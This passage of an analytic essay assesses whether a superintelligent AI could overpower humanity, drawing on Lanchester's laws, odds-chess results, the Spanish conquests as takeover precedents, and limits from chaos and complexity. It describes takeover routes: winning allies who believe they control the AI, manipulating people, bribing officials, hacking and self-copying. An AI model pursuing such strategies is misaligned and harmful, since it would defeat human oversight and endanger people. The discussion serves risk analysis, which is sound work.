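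Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from technology. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would attack with inventions people had not thought possible, and they compare humanity's position with that of the Aztecs facing guns. On this view, the weaker side can't tell how far behind it is, because it doesn't know what can be built. If so, estimates of an AI's chances based on known weapons will be too low. But if nobody can measure the gap, that is a reason for uncertainty more than for confidence.

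Quirk adds that an AI would have many possible routes to victory and would need only one to work. With twenty independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 64 per cent. But the routes may not be independent. If all twenty required the AI to prepare in secret, and it had only a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden, its overall chance could not exceed 10 per cent.

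### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much fighting quality it takes to make up for a shortage of numbers. Suppose that one side has *A* units and the other has *B*. Each unit on the first side puts *α* enemies out of action per hour, and each unit on the second side puts *β* out of action. If everyone can fire at anyone, the first side loses *βB* units per hour and the second loses *αA*. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

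*αA*² − *βB*²

Under the square law of combat, a side's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number, and the stronger side wins. A side outnumbered ten to one therefore needs units a hundred times as good to match its enemy. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to deal with.

In hand-to-hand fighting, each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time, and the extra soldiers on the larger side have to wait their turn. Losses then depend on how many duels are going on, and the constant quantity is

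*αA* − *βB*

Under this linear law, a side that faces ten times its own numbers needs only ten times the quality.

A hundredfold advantage is less extreme than it sounds, because quality includes defence. Soldiers who hit ten times as often as their enemies and are ten times as hard to hit have a hundredfold advantage. The smaller side can also try to avoid fighting all its enemies at once. Under the square law, 100 soldiers need a hundredfold advantage to fight 1,000 together, but only a tenfold advantage to fight them in ten separate groups of 100.

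The laws leave out surprise, supplies, morale and surrender, and real battles seldom follow either one closely. Still, they suggest that an AI's prospects would depend heavily on whether its opponents acted together. Under both laws, skill can't replace resources entirely, because if *A* is zero, the first side has no strength, however large *α* is. A program without weapons, money or helpers would have to get some before its skill in a conflict mattered.

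### Chess without a queen

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, another review of the book, from the newsletter Understanding AI, objects that chess is a poor model for a conflict with AI. Chess players start with equal resources, so even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. Chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, is a closer comparison.

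Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that volunteers have adapted into bots that play at odds against anyone on the website Lichess. The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers. The table gives results from November 2024 to March 2026.

| Leela starts without | Time per player | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | Won 8.5–0.5 |
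| A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A knight | Classical (long games) | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |
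| A queen | 1 minute | Players rated above 3000 for such games on Lichess | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses |

In short games, the chess engine Leela's skill is worth more than a rook, even against the best players in the world. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that starting a rook ahead instead of a knight ahead helped Nakamura less than he expected. He lost again, by 9.5 to 4.5. He drew a match in which he started a queen ahead, but those games were even faster.

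Xiong's win came in a contest that Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore the bot over 30 games. Several other grandmasters and nine international masters (the next title down) failed. Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, succeeded after losing the first day.

Thinking time matters about as much as the extra pieces. In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each against Leela's bots, which moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman calculates that Leela performed at a rating of 2321 when giving rook odds, compared with 2909 in blitz. He estimates that in such long games, a typical international master, rated about 2400, would score 50 per cent with an extra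 rook, and a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600, would do so with an extra knight.

How far skill can make up for missing pieces therefore depends on how long the weaker side has to think. When Leela gives up a queen for a knight in three-minute games, its skill is enough against ordinary grandmasters but not against Xiong. When it gives up a whole queen in one-minute games, it still beats most very strong players. But in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman says that the best players can come out ahead if they get an extra minute, or an extra second per move. He also suggested, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would have made Nakamura's knight-odds match about even. Another participant doubted that a few minutes could matter so much.

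Even a near-beginner can beat the chess bot Leela if its handicap is large enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the bot's games, had only ever played about 15 ordinary games of chess and had repeatedly lost to Leela when it started without a queen. When Leela started without its bishops and knights, the commenter won after about nine attempts. Once Leela had only a king and a rook left, it had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. Leela's skill consists largely of finding good combinations of moves, so it had little chance to use that skill with so few pieces.

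Leela succeeds at odds by trying to provoke human mistakes. The English grandmaster Sadler says that playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the bot often sacrifices more pawns to do so. It avoids exchanging pieces because exchanges would simplify the game. Its developers trained it against programs that imitate human players. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it at rook odds played with at least 97 per cent accuracy by Lichess's measure, and some players with 90 to 92 per cent accuracy lost.

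These results count against the belief that a large material advantage always defeats superior intelligence. The evidence is somewhat rough, since Kaufman is reporting on his own bots, and the analysis of Leela's games suggests the statistics overstate its strength. Kaufman's results also depended on training and many adjustments for this specific task. By December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games. An AI trying to take control of the world might study people closely, but it could hardly practise the whole contest that often.

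### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Unlike chess pieces, armies can change sides. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that small forces have conquered large parts of the world by recruiting their opponents' troops. He is responding to the idea that an AI starting in one laboratory would need godlike technology to take over, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

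Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and then fled the capital, Tenochtitlán, with heavy losses. When he returned in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. The city fell that August.

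Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Incas were suffering from a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro seized their emperor at a meeting and ruled through him, and later through puppet rulers. In the third case, Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

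Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all this. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, also from 2020, he says that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that they mostly fought with swords. Many of them gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He also doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquering foreign peoples and the locals had none of resisting them.

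The guess about experience makes the analogy with AI less direct. Kokotajlo acknowledges that an AI would have no experience of taking over the world, and he can only suggest that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits.

By one estimate, Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlán had. To defeat that whole army, the Spaniards would have needed a thousandfold advantage in quality under Lanchester's linear law, and a millionfold advantage under his square law. There is no sign that their swords and horses gave them an advantage of either size. But by the final siege the two armies were roughly equal in size, so the Spaniards didn't need one that large.

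Kokotajlo's model of conquest fits these figures. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The conqueror starts with small fights, and each victory brings allies who help in the next one. If an AI could do the same, it would only need to be stronger than those resisting it at each stage, rather than everyone else combined. This would give an AI that met only the weak version of the godlike assumption a path to takeover, provided it could win and keep allies.

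### What historians say about the conquest

The historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a small band of Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), he writes that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the attackers during the siege. Kokotajlo's own figures imply about the same share. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, the people the Aztecs belonged to, and many were the empire's own subjects.

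These allies decided for themselves when to fight. At the end of June 1521, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured and executed 68 others, about a tenth of the company. Tens of thousands of the allies then went home. They came back in July, when the defenders were retreating. Restall regards the siege as "a Mexican tragedy" that Spaniards helped bring about, rather than a Spanish military action.

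Restall also disputes that the conquest was quick. When the last emperor surrendered, about 1,000 Spaniards were present, and they were far from controlling Mexico. The city-states Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were well placed to take over the region. Spaniards and their allies kept fighting in and around the old empire for another 26 years. Restall traces the idea that the conquest was an astonishing achievement to the conquistadors, who wrote their accounts to promote themselves.

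Tlaxcala had its own reasons to join the Spaniards. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that it had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards when they first arrived, then supplied them with food, shelter, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. Carballo thinks the collapse of the Aztec Empire would have been impossible without native allies.

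The role of disease is harder to judge. Restall notes that the defenders of Tenochtitlán were suffering from smallpox and starvation. Kokotajlo replies, in the comments under his essay, that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled the city, and that it killed his allies as well. He also points out that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. But Afonso only wanted ports, so his conquest was the least complete of the examples as well as the one least helped by disease and civil war.

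Kokotajlo denies choosing his examples to suit his argument. He thinks three such successes from the same small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end. An estimate of a small force's chances based only on the famous conquests will therefore be too high.

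### Whether needing allies is a weakness

A critic can reasonably say that other Mexican peoples defeated the Aztec Empire. On this reading, the conquest is poor evidence that skill and technology can outweigh numbers, because the winning side also had the advantage in numbers. It is also a poor illustration of Yudkowsky and Soares's point about unfamiliar weapons, because although guns helped, Cortés still needed a huge allied army to take Tenochtitlan two years after he landed.

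But the critic's reading doesn't explain why Spain ended up in charge for three centuries when the Tlaxcaltecs had contributed far more soldiers than Cortés. Carballo argues that the allies misunderstood what they were joining. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually taxed the places it conquered and left their politics and religion alone, but Spain was beginning to rule its American subjects directly. The Tlaxcaltecs made a sensible choice given the customs they knew, and they did keep some autonomy during the sixteenth century.

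The Spaniards depended on their allies, which made them vulnerable but did not prevent them from winning. In the summer of 1521, the allies could have ended the siege by staying home, but they had no strong reason to do so while the Aztecs seemed the greater threat. By the time Spain was the greater threat, war and disease had killed many of the people who might have resisted it, and Spain could send more settlers across the ocean.

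To draw the comparison with AI, Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, rather than one between humans and robots. The side with advisers wins, and the advisers somehow end up in control. In this scenario, the AI needs some people to believe, wrongly, that they are using it against their rivals, but it doesn't have to outfight humanity.

Unlike the Tlaxcaltecs, people today can read about what happened to earlier allies of this kind. But this knowledge would help only if they recognised that they were in a similar position. A government that feared a rival state more than its own AI might make the same choice as Tlaxcala, for the same reasons.

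### From boards and battlefields to AI

Chess and conquest are imperfect guides to a conflict with AI. Chess results are precise because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and neither can bring in more pieces or refuse to play. In a real conflict, an AI might benefit from hiding its plans, but people could also cut off its electricity. Understanding AI adds that in war, politics and biology even very clever people need experiments to find out what works, so plans often fail in unexpected ways.

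The conquests were real conflicts with allies, secrets and surprises, but both sides were human. The Spaniards could hold land and office in their own names, and another Spaniard could take over if one died. They didn't rely on the Aztecs for survival the way an AI would, at least at first, rely on people to run its computers. But the difference in ability between Cortés and his opponents was small compared with the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. If modest advantages were enough to exploit a divided society, larger ones might be enough to exploit a less divided one.

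Neither comparison includes defenders with their own AI. Understanding AI points out that a person who is losing to a chess program can start another copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives the person about an even chance of winning. With an extra rook, the person should win almost every time. The newsletter expects rival laboratories to match the first superhuman AI within months, so any rogue system would face "humans advised by the second-best AI".

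Kokotajlo considered a world like this in 2020, and thought that one AI might still take over if it was somewhat better than the others. The Spaniards, after all, were only somewhat better armed than their enemies. But their strongest local enemies were fighting each other. An AI with a small lead would need its opponents to be similarly divided, though one with a large lead might not. Odds chess suggests that even with a large lead, much would depend on how long its opponents had to respond.

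## What no mind could do, however intelligent

The chess matches show how much a large lead in skill can matter, but the task limits how large that lead can be. Leela could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because anyone who knows the game can force a draw. The strong version of the godlike assumption, in which a superintelligence can do almost anything, is therefore true only if almost every task can be done far better than humans can do it.

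*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) calls the difference between human ability at a task and the best possible ability "headroom". Headroom can be small because a task is too easy or too unpredictable. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so a machine has little room to improve. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot once the ball has bounced a few times, so even the best possible planner does badly. Chess has plenty of headroom because it is hard enough that people play imperfectly but regular enough that a better mind can play better.

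Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind say a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they support this with a list of limits that would apply to any mind. The table paraphrases their list.

| Kind of limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum of energy and space |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather can't be hurried unless a good enough simulation can replace them |
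| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to build, and building the others takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements are never exact, which restricts prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems need more steps than any computer could carry out |
| Logic | No program can answer every precise question, such as whether any given program will ever stop running |

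Some of these limits are too distant to matter much. Landauer's principle, for example, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. According to AI Impacts, a machine running at that limit on the energy a human brain uses could do 10²² to 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the brain itself, based on its neurons' connections and firing rates, range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. So a machine could do at least 100,000 times as much computing on the same energy before reaching the limit. The limit on the speed of light wouldn't protect people much either, since a signal can circle the Earth in under a seventh of a second.

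Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of limits rarely settles practical questions, such as whether a superintelligence could simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Answering those questions requires examining each limit more closely.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The clearest limit on prediction comes from chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify small errors exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives a simple example in which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs, set at the corners of a triangle near the top of a pinball table. The ball's motion follows rules from school geometry, and the player wants to know where it will go.

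Suppose that the player's estimate of the ball's sideways position is wrong by a tiny distance *d*. The discs are curved, so the ball strikes a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way from the spot the player expected. If the disc has radius *R*, the difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*. A bounce doubles it, to 2*d*/*R*. The ball then travels at least a distance *L* to the next disc, and by the time it arrives, the angle has turned into a sideways error of at least

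(2*L*/*R*) × *d*

Every later bounce multiplies the error by the same factor. Heninger uses discs with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart, which makes the factor 5. If the first error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows to only 0.04 millimetres after eight bounces. After twelve it is 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the next disc in the centre might miss it.

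A cleverer player can't avoid this by starting with a smaller error. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more exactly than that makes its velocity less certain, which spoils the prediction after a similar number of bounces. Better instruments also help only a little. By Heninger's formula, someone who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and knowing it a million times more exactly adds fewer than nine.

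Weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, report that after about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Such a guess remains useful because chaos often leaves averages predictable. A forecaster can say that July will probably be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on 14 July. In some chaotic systems, however, even the averages shift unpredictably.

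### Predicting people

If human behaviour is chaotic too, one kind of story about superintelligence is impossible. In a version AI Impacts describes, an AI locked inside a computer makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories for tiny lethal robots. The AI would have to predict exactly how many people and their surroundings would behave, and its plan would fail at the first link it couldn't predict.

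AI Impacts also doubts that an AI could rehearse a speech on a simulated copy of its listener and pick the words that worked. Chaos in neurons typically magnifies errors within a second, so where the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy possible would soon behave differently from the original. Heninger and Johnson caution that single neurons and small networks can be chaotic or not, depending on the circumstances, and that nobody knows how much of the brain's chaos affects what people do.

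The argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI could control minds perfectly, but little reason to doubt that it could manipulate people in ordinary ways. Fraudsters and advertisers use messages that work on enough people, without simulating anyone's neurons. An AI could do the same with better messages and more patience. A commenter under Heninger and Johnson's essay makes roughly this point, noting that people manipulate one another all the time without being superintelligent. Another takes some comfort in the idea that chaos might force a manipulator to keep intervening, so that a victim would recover on a trip to the countryside. AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, and guesses that the limit is fairly low, but had not made the comparison.

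On the Swedish tests, doctors and economists outscored mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman draw a broader conclusion from this, according to a summary by AI Impacts. They think intelligence helps most with short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, and that long-term goals depend on rules of thumb. If so, a chief executive with AI advisers might be able to compete with a company run by a superintelligence.

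AI Impacts accepts part of this but rejects the conclusion. Good rules of thumb are hard to find, and intelligence still helps somewhat in a chaotic world. The Swedish pattern could also arise if few people are both very clever and very charming and companies choose charm. The gap between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than one would expect but still not close to zero, because many things people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable.

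### What a complexity bound rules out

A pinball player lacks exact measurements, but in other problems the solver has all the information and still faces too many steps. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen uses chess as an example. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. No computer could check them all. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he applies the same reasoning to an AI that tries to remove every obstacle to its goals. It could never finish planning, because it would have to account for hurricanes, termites, tree roots and sunspots as well as people, and for the ways its plans might interfere with one another.

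Computers play chess far better than people while ignoring most of the possible games. An AI that wanted power could likewise deal with the obstacles that mattered most and leave the rest for later. To show that a task is beyond any mind, someone has to prove that no shortcut exists, not just that the number of possibilities is huge.

AI systems produced a famous proof of this kind in November 2026. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, called the permanent and the determinant. To find the permanent, you choose one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the chosen numbers, and add up the results for every possible choice. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant is the same except that half the products are subtracted, which makes it *ad* − *bc*.

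A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Specialists write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the formulas that short sequences of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. In *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, Faisal (2026) describes the 70-page proof found by Anthropic's model Claude, which comes with about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Zhang (2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later.

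The theorem covers every method that uses only additions and multiplications, including those nobody has thought of. As the table grows, the number of steps must eventually exceed any fixed power of the table's size. A superintelligence could not avoid this limit, just as it could not find a largest prime number.

Despite the theorem, a laptop can easily find the permanent of a small table, such as one with 20 rows. The theorem also covers only exact answers. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2001 that a computer can efficiently approximate the permanent of any table without negative numbers. Real computers can also do more with ones and zeros than add and multiply. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that this is why the result does not settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP.

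P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Checking that a school timetable has no clashes is easy, but finding one that works may be hard. Most experts expect a proof that P and NP differ, which would mean that no method can quickly solve every timetable problem. Schools could still make timetables, because a real timetable is seldom among the hardest cases and doesn't have to be perfect. Genewein and colleagues also note that complexity limits often describe the worst case and that approximate methods often do much better in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while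 secret codes remain unbroken.

### Limits that people only supposed

Other supposed limits lack a proof. The school method for multiplying two long numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about *n*² steps for numbers with *n* digits. Murtagh (2026) writes in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for millennia that no method could be faster. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one.

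Later methods reduced the work to about *n* log *n* steps. They use the fast Fourier transform, which converts each number's digits into a form that a computer can multiply point by point, instead of multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. The computer then converts the result back and carries the digits. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs slightly fewer steps, so the many mathematicians who believed that *n* log *n* was the limit were wrong again.

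Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains the new method in *What AI math is like* (2026) but warns that it is "galactic", a term for algorithms that outperform others only on numbers too large for anyone to use. He says the same of most of the recent algorithms found by AI. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, says a related improvement makes the Fourier transform faster only in a very theoretical sense.

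*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI also proved a limit on how few operations the Fourier transform can take. If each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, the minimum for *N* samples is roughly *N* times the square root of log *N*. The method that engineers have used since 1965 takes roughly *N* times log *N*. For a million samples, log *N* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so in this model no future mind could improve on that method by more than a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constant factors.

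For matrices, which are tables of numbers like those above, the surprise was instead that multiplying them takes more work than expected. Doubling the width of the tables makes the school method do 8 times as much work. Many researchers had long conjectured that the best possible method would need only about 4 times as much, hardly more than it takes to write the numbers down. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's result that even the best possible method's work must grow as the width to the power 9/4, which is about 4.8 times as much for each doubling.

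People are therefore poor judges of the limits of computation, and they err in both directions. This matters to the dispute about power because secret codes depend on supposed limits. Nobody has proved that the codes protecting banks and armies are hard to break, and even a proof that P and NP differ would not show it. Buterin lists a new quantum algorithm that attacks lattices, the mathematical structures behind many newer codes. He also lists a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had long used to argue that other problems are hard. A plan to contain a superintelligence by encryption would rely on the kind of assumption that failed several times in 2026.

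### Knowledge that thinking cannot supply

In "That Alien Message", a 2008 story, Yudkowsky made an extreme claim about how much a mind could learn from very little. He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by "the third frame of a falling apple". It might not be the superintelligence's favourite theory, but it would be one it was directly considering.

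The blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, tested this claim in detail. From the way patterns shift between a few frames, a superintelligence might work out that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object, and then that it speeds up as it falls. Working out why it falls would be harder. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, so two apples falling side by side should drift together. But for 100-gram apples half a metre apart, titotal puts the force at about two trillionths of a newton, which is ten billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze.

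The webcam would therefore show two apples falling at the same rate, with no visible attraction between them. The same thing would be seen on an accelerating spaceship. To favour gravity as the explanation, the superintelligence would have to suppose that there was an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took even finer evidence, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. At the end, titotal reveals that the sample pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained no law of gravity.

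Defenders can reply that Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be on the list. Its equations are short, and a mind with unlimited computing power might consider every short theory before it saw any pictures. Genewein and colleagues describe an idealised agent of this type, called AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the worlds that a computer could simulate. It gives simpler ones more weight and adjusts the weights as observations arrive. No other agent can do better on average across all those worlds. But AIXI also starts out ignorant and has to explore, and no real computer could run it. A list of billions of theories that includes the right one is of little use to someone who wants to build something that works, because they need to know which theory is true.

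As titotal concedes, an actual AI would start with far more than three frames. It would have read every physics textbook. The limit still applies where existing measurements run out. To think about that limit, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposes asking, in the same way, about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

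How much intelligence can achieve depends on what else the task requires. Amodei repeats Kelly's points about particle physics and living cells, and adds that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Unlike Kelly, he argues that these constraints limit intelligence most at first, and that over time intelligence makes it possible to get around more of them, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

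Amodei's evidence comes from biology, where he used to work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei believes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. This is an informed guess from someone whose company sells AI, but it is hard to explain the CRISPR delay by a lack of data.

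Heylighen is more pessimistic. He accepts that extra computing power greatly improves performance at chess, programming and proving theorems, but he expects diminishing returns for societies, markets and ecosystems, because there is "simply no unlimited supply of reliable information". Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime at what moment, because nobody has data on people's passing feelings and circumstances. Some information is impossible to collect, such as how a patient who took one drug would have fared on another. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) examines this kind of missing data in the choice of treatments, and suggests that intelligence includes avoiding unfounded certainty without discarding credible evidence.

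Amodei and Heylighen disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different tasks. A tool for editing genes works in every laboratory, but a prediction about one person's crime depends on facts that are gone by the next day. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) starts from the premise that AI does all of science's computer work better and more cheaply than people. It concludes that something else then becomes scarce, and it treats fields where all the research can be done on a computer separately. Mathematics is one such field, which helps explain why AI has advanced so far there.

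### When the engineering is already known

Some problems persist even when everyone knows how to solve them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama once heard an engineer from a leading AI company say that AI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to poor cities. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation, shopkeepers don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed water mafias buy water where it is cheap, sell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who interferes. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligence might understand these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

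He also argues that making things depends on trial and error that no machine could replace with simulation. That goes too far, because car makers already crash simulated cars before real ones, and so build fewer prototypes. But they still crash real cars, and a factory takes time to build no matter who designs it.

The water example is a strong reply to people who think problems persist only because nobody has been clever enough to solve them. But the limit it describes is quite different from the pinball's. Nobody, however skilled, can predict the thirteenth bounce, whereas a skilled mayor might compensate the workers, stagger the roadworks and find a lender the finance minister trusts. Some cities have good water partly because somebody managed to do this. The obstacles are people with interests of their own, so overcoming them takes power. An AI that was very good at bargaining might succeed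 where others had failed, if it had something to bargain with.

Obstacles like these also restrain a well-behaved AI more than a dangerous one. Amodei lists human constraints among the things that limit intelligence, and observes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get around them. A misaligned AI might bribe the minister or threaten the mafia. It might not want to build anything, and wrecking a city's water supply takes far less cooperation than creating one.

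### Winning without foresight

The main reply to all these limits is that they apply to an AI's opponents too. To win a conflict with people, an AI only needs to do better than they do. If people can foresee three bounces of the pinball and an AI can foresee eight, the AI has a large advantage, even though neither can foresee twelve.

An AI can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Heninger himself points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it safely, and keep it away from the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calls this "what 'controlling' usually looks like". People with roofs over their heads can live comfortably without knowing next month's weather. Similarly, an AI seeking power could earn money, make itself useful and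 prepare for several outcomes without foreseeing which would occur.

A superintelligent AI might be able to steer chaotic systems that it couldn't avoid. These systems respond strongly to small pushes, so someone who keeps measuring and correcting can sometimes guide a system that they could never predict from the start. AI Impacts gives the example of seeding clouds to influence the weather, which would need new adjustments every day. An AI that relied on this kind of steering would need constant access to sensors and the means to act, and its opponents could try to cut it off from both.

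These limits also help defenders. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses by rolling a die will, in the long run, win about as often as they lose against any opponent, however intelligent. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggests that people could protect themselves in a similar way, by basing some decisions on randomness that an AI couldn't influence. An AI that needed a new weapon would probably also have to test it, which takes equipment and time and gives people a chance to notice. Extra time helped the players facing Leela a great deal.

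Together, the limits on prediction, computation and knowledge rule out the strong version. No AI will foresee events in detail or deduce whatever it likes from a few observations, so we should set aside stories of takeover that depend on such powers. The weak version is compatible with these limits, since an AI could beat the best hacker or the best laboratory without exceeding them. The middle version is compatible with them too, but its defenders can't support it by saying that a superintelligence could do anything.

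Defenders therefore have to argue for the middle version one skill at a time. Their case is stronger for hacking than for designing a new disease or a new kind of factory, because hacking would be held up less by slow experiments and missing data. An attacker who has a copy of the target's software can test thousands of ideas on it as fast as the computer can run them, without waiting for cells to grow or asking anyone's permission.

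## Why an AI might be a population instead of an individual

An AI attacker can test those ideas at the same time by running many copies of itself and giving each one a different idea. Its ability to copy itself is also the strongest reply to the lone-genius objection.

The reply works only if the copies are numerous and cooperate well enough to count as an organisation. There is much better evidence that they could be numerous than that they would cooperate.

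### What software can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds over biological ones, and expect all of them to grow as computers improve. The simplest is speed. A language model can already read several books in seconds, and extra computing power lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. Today's systems have also memorised large parts of the internet, and their working memory could become far larger than a person's. An AI can also move to a better computer, whereas people keep the same brain for life.

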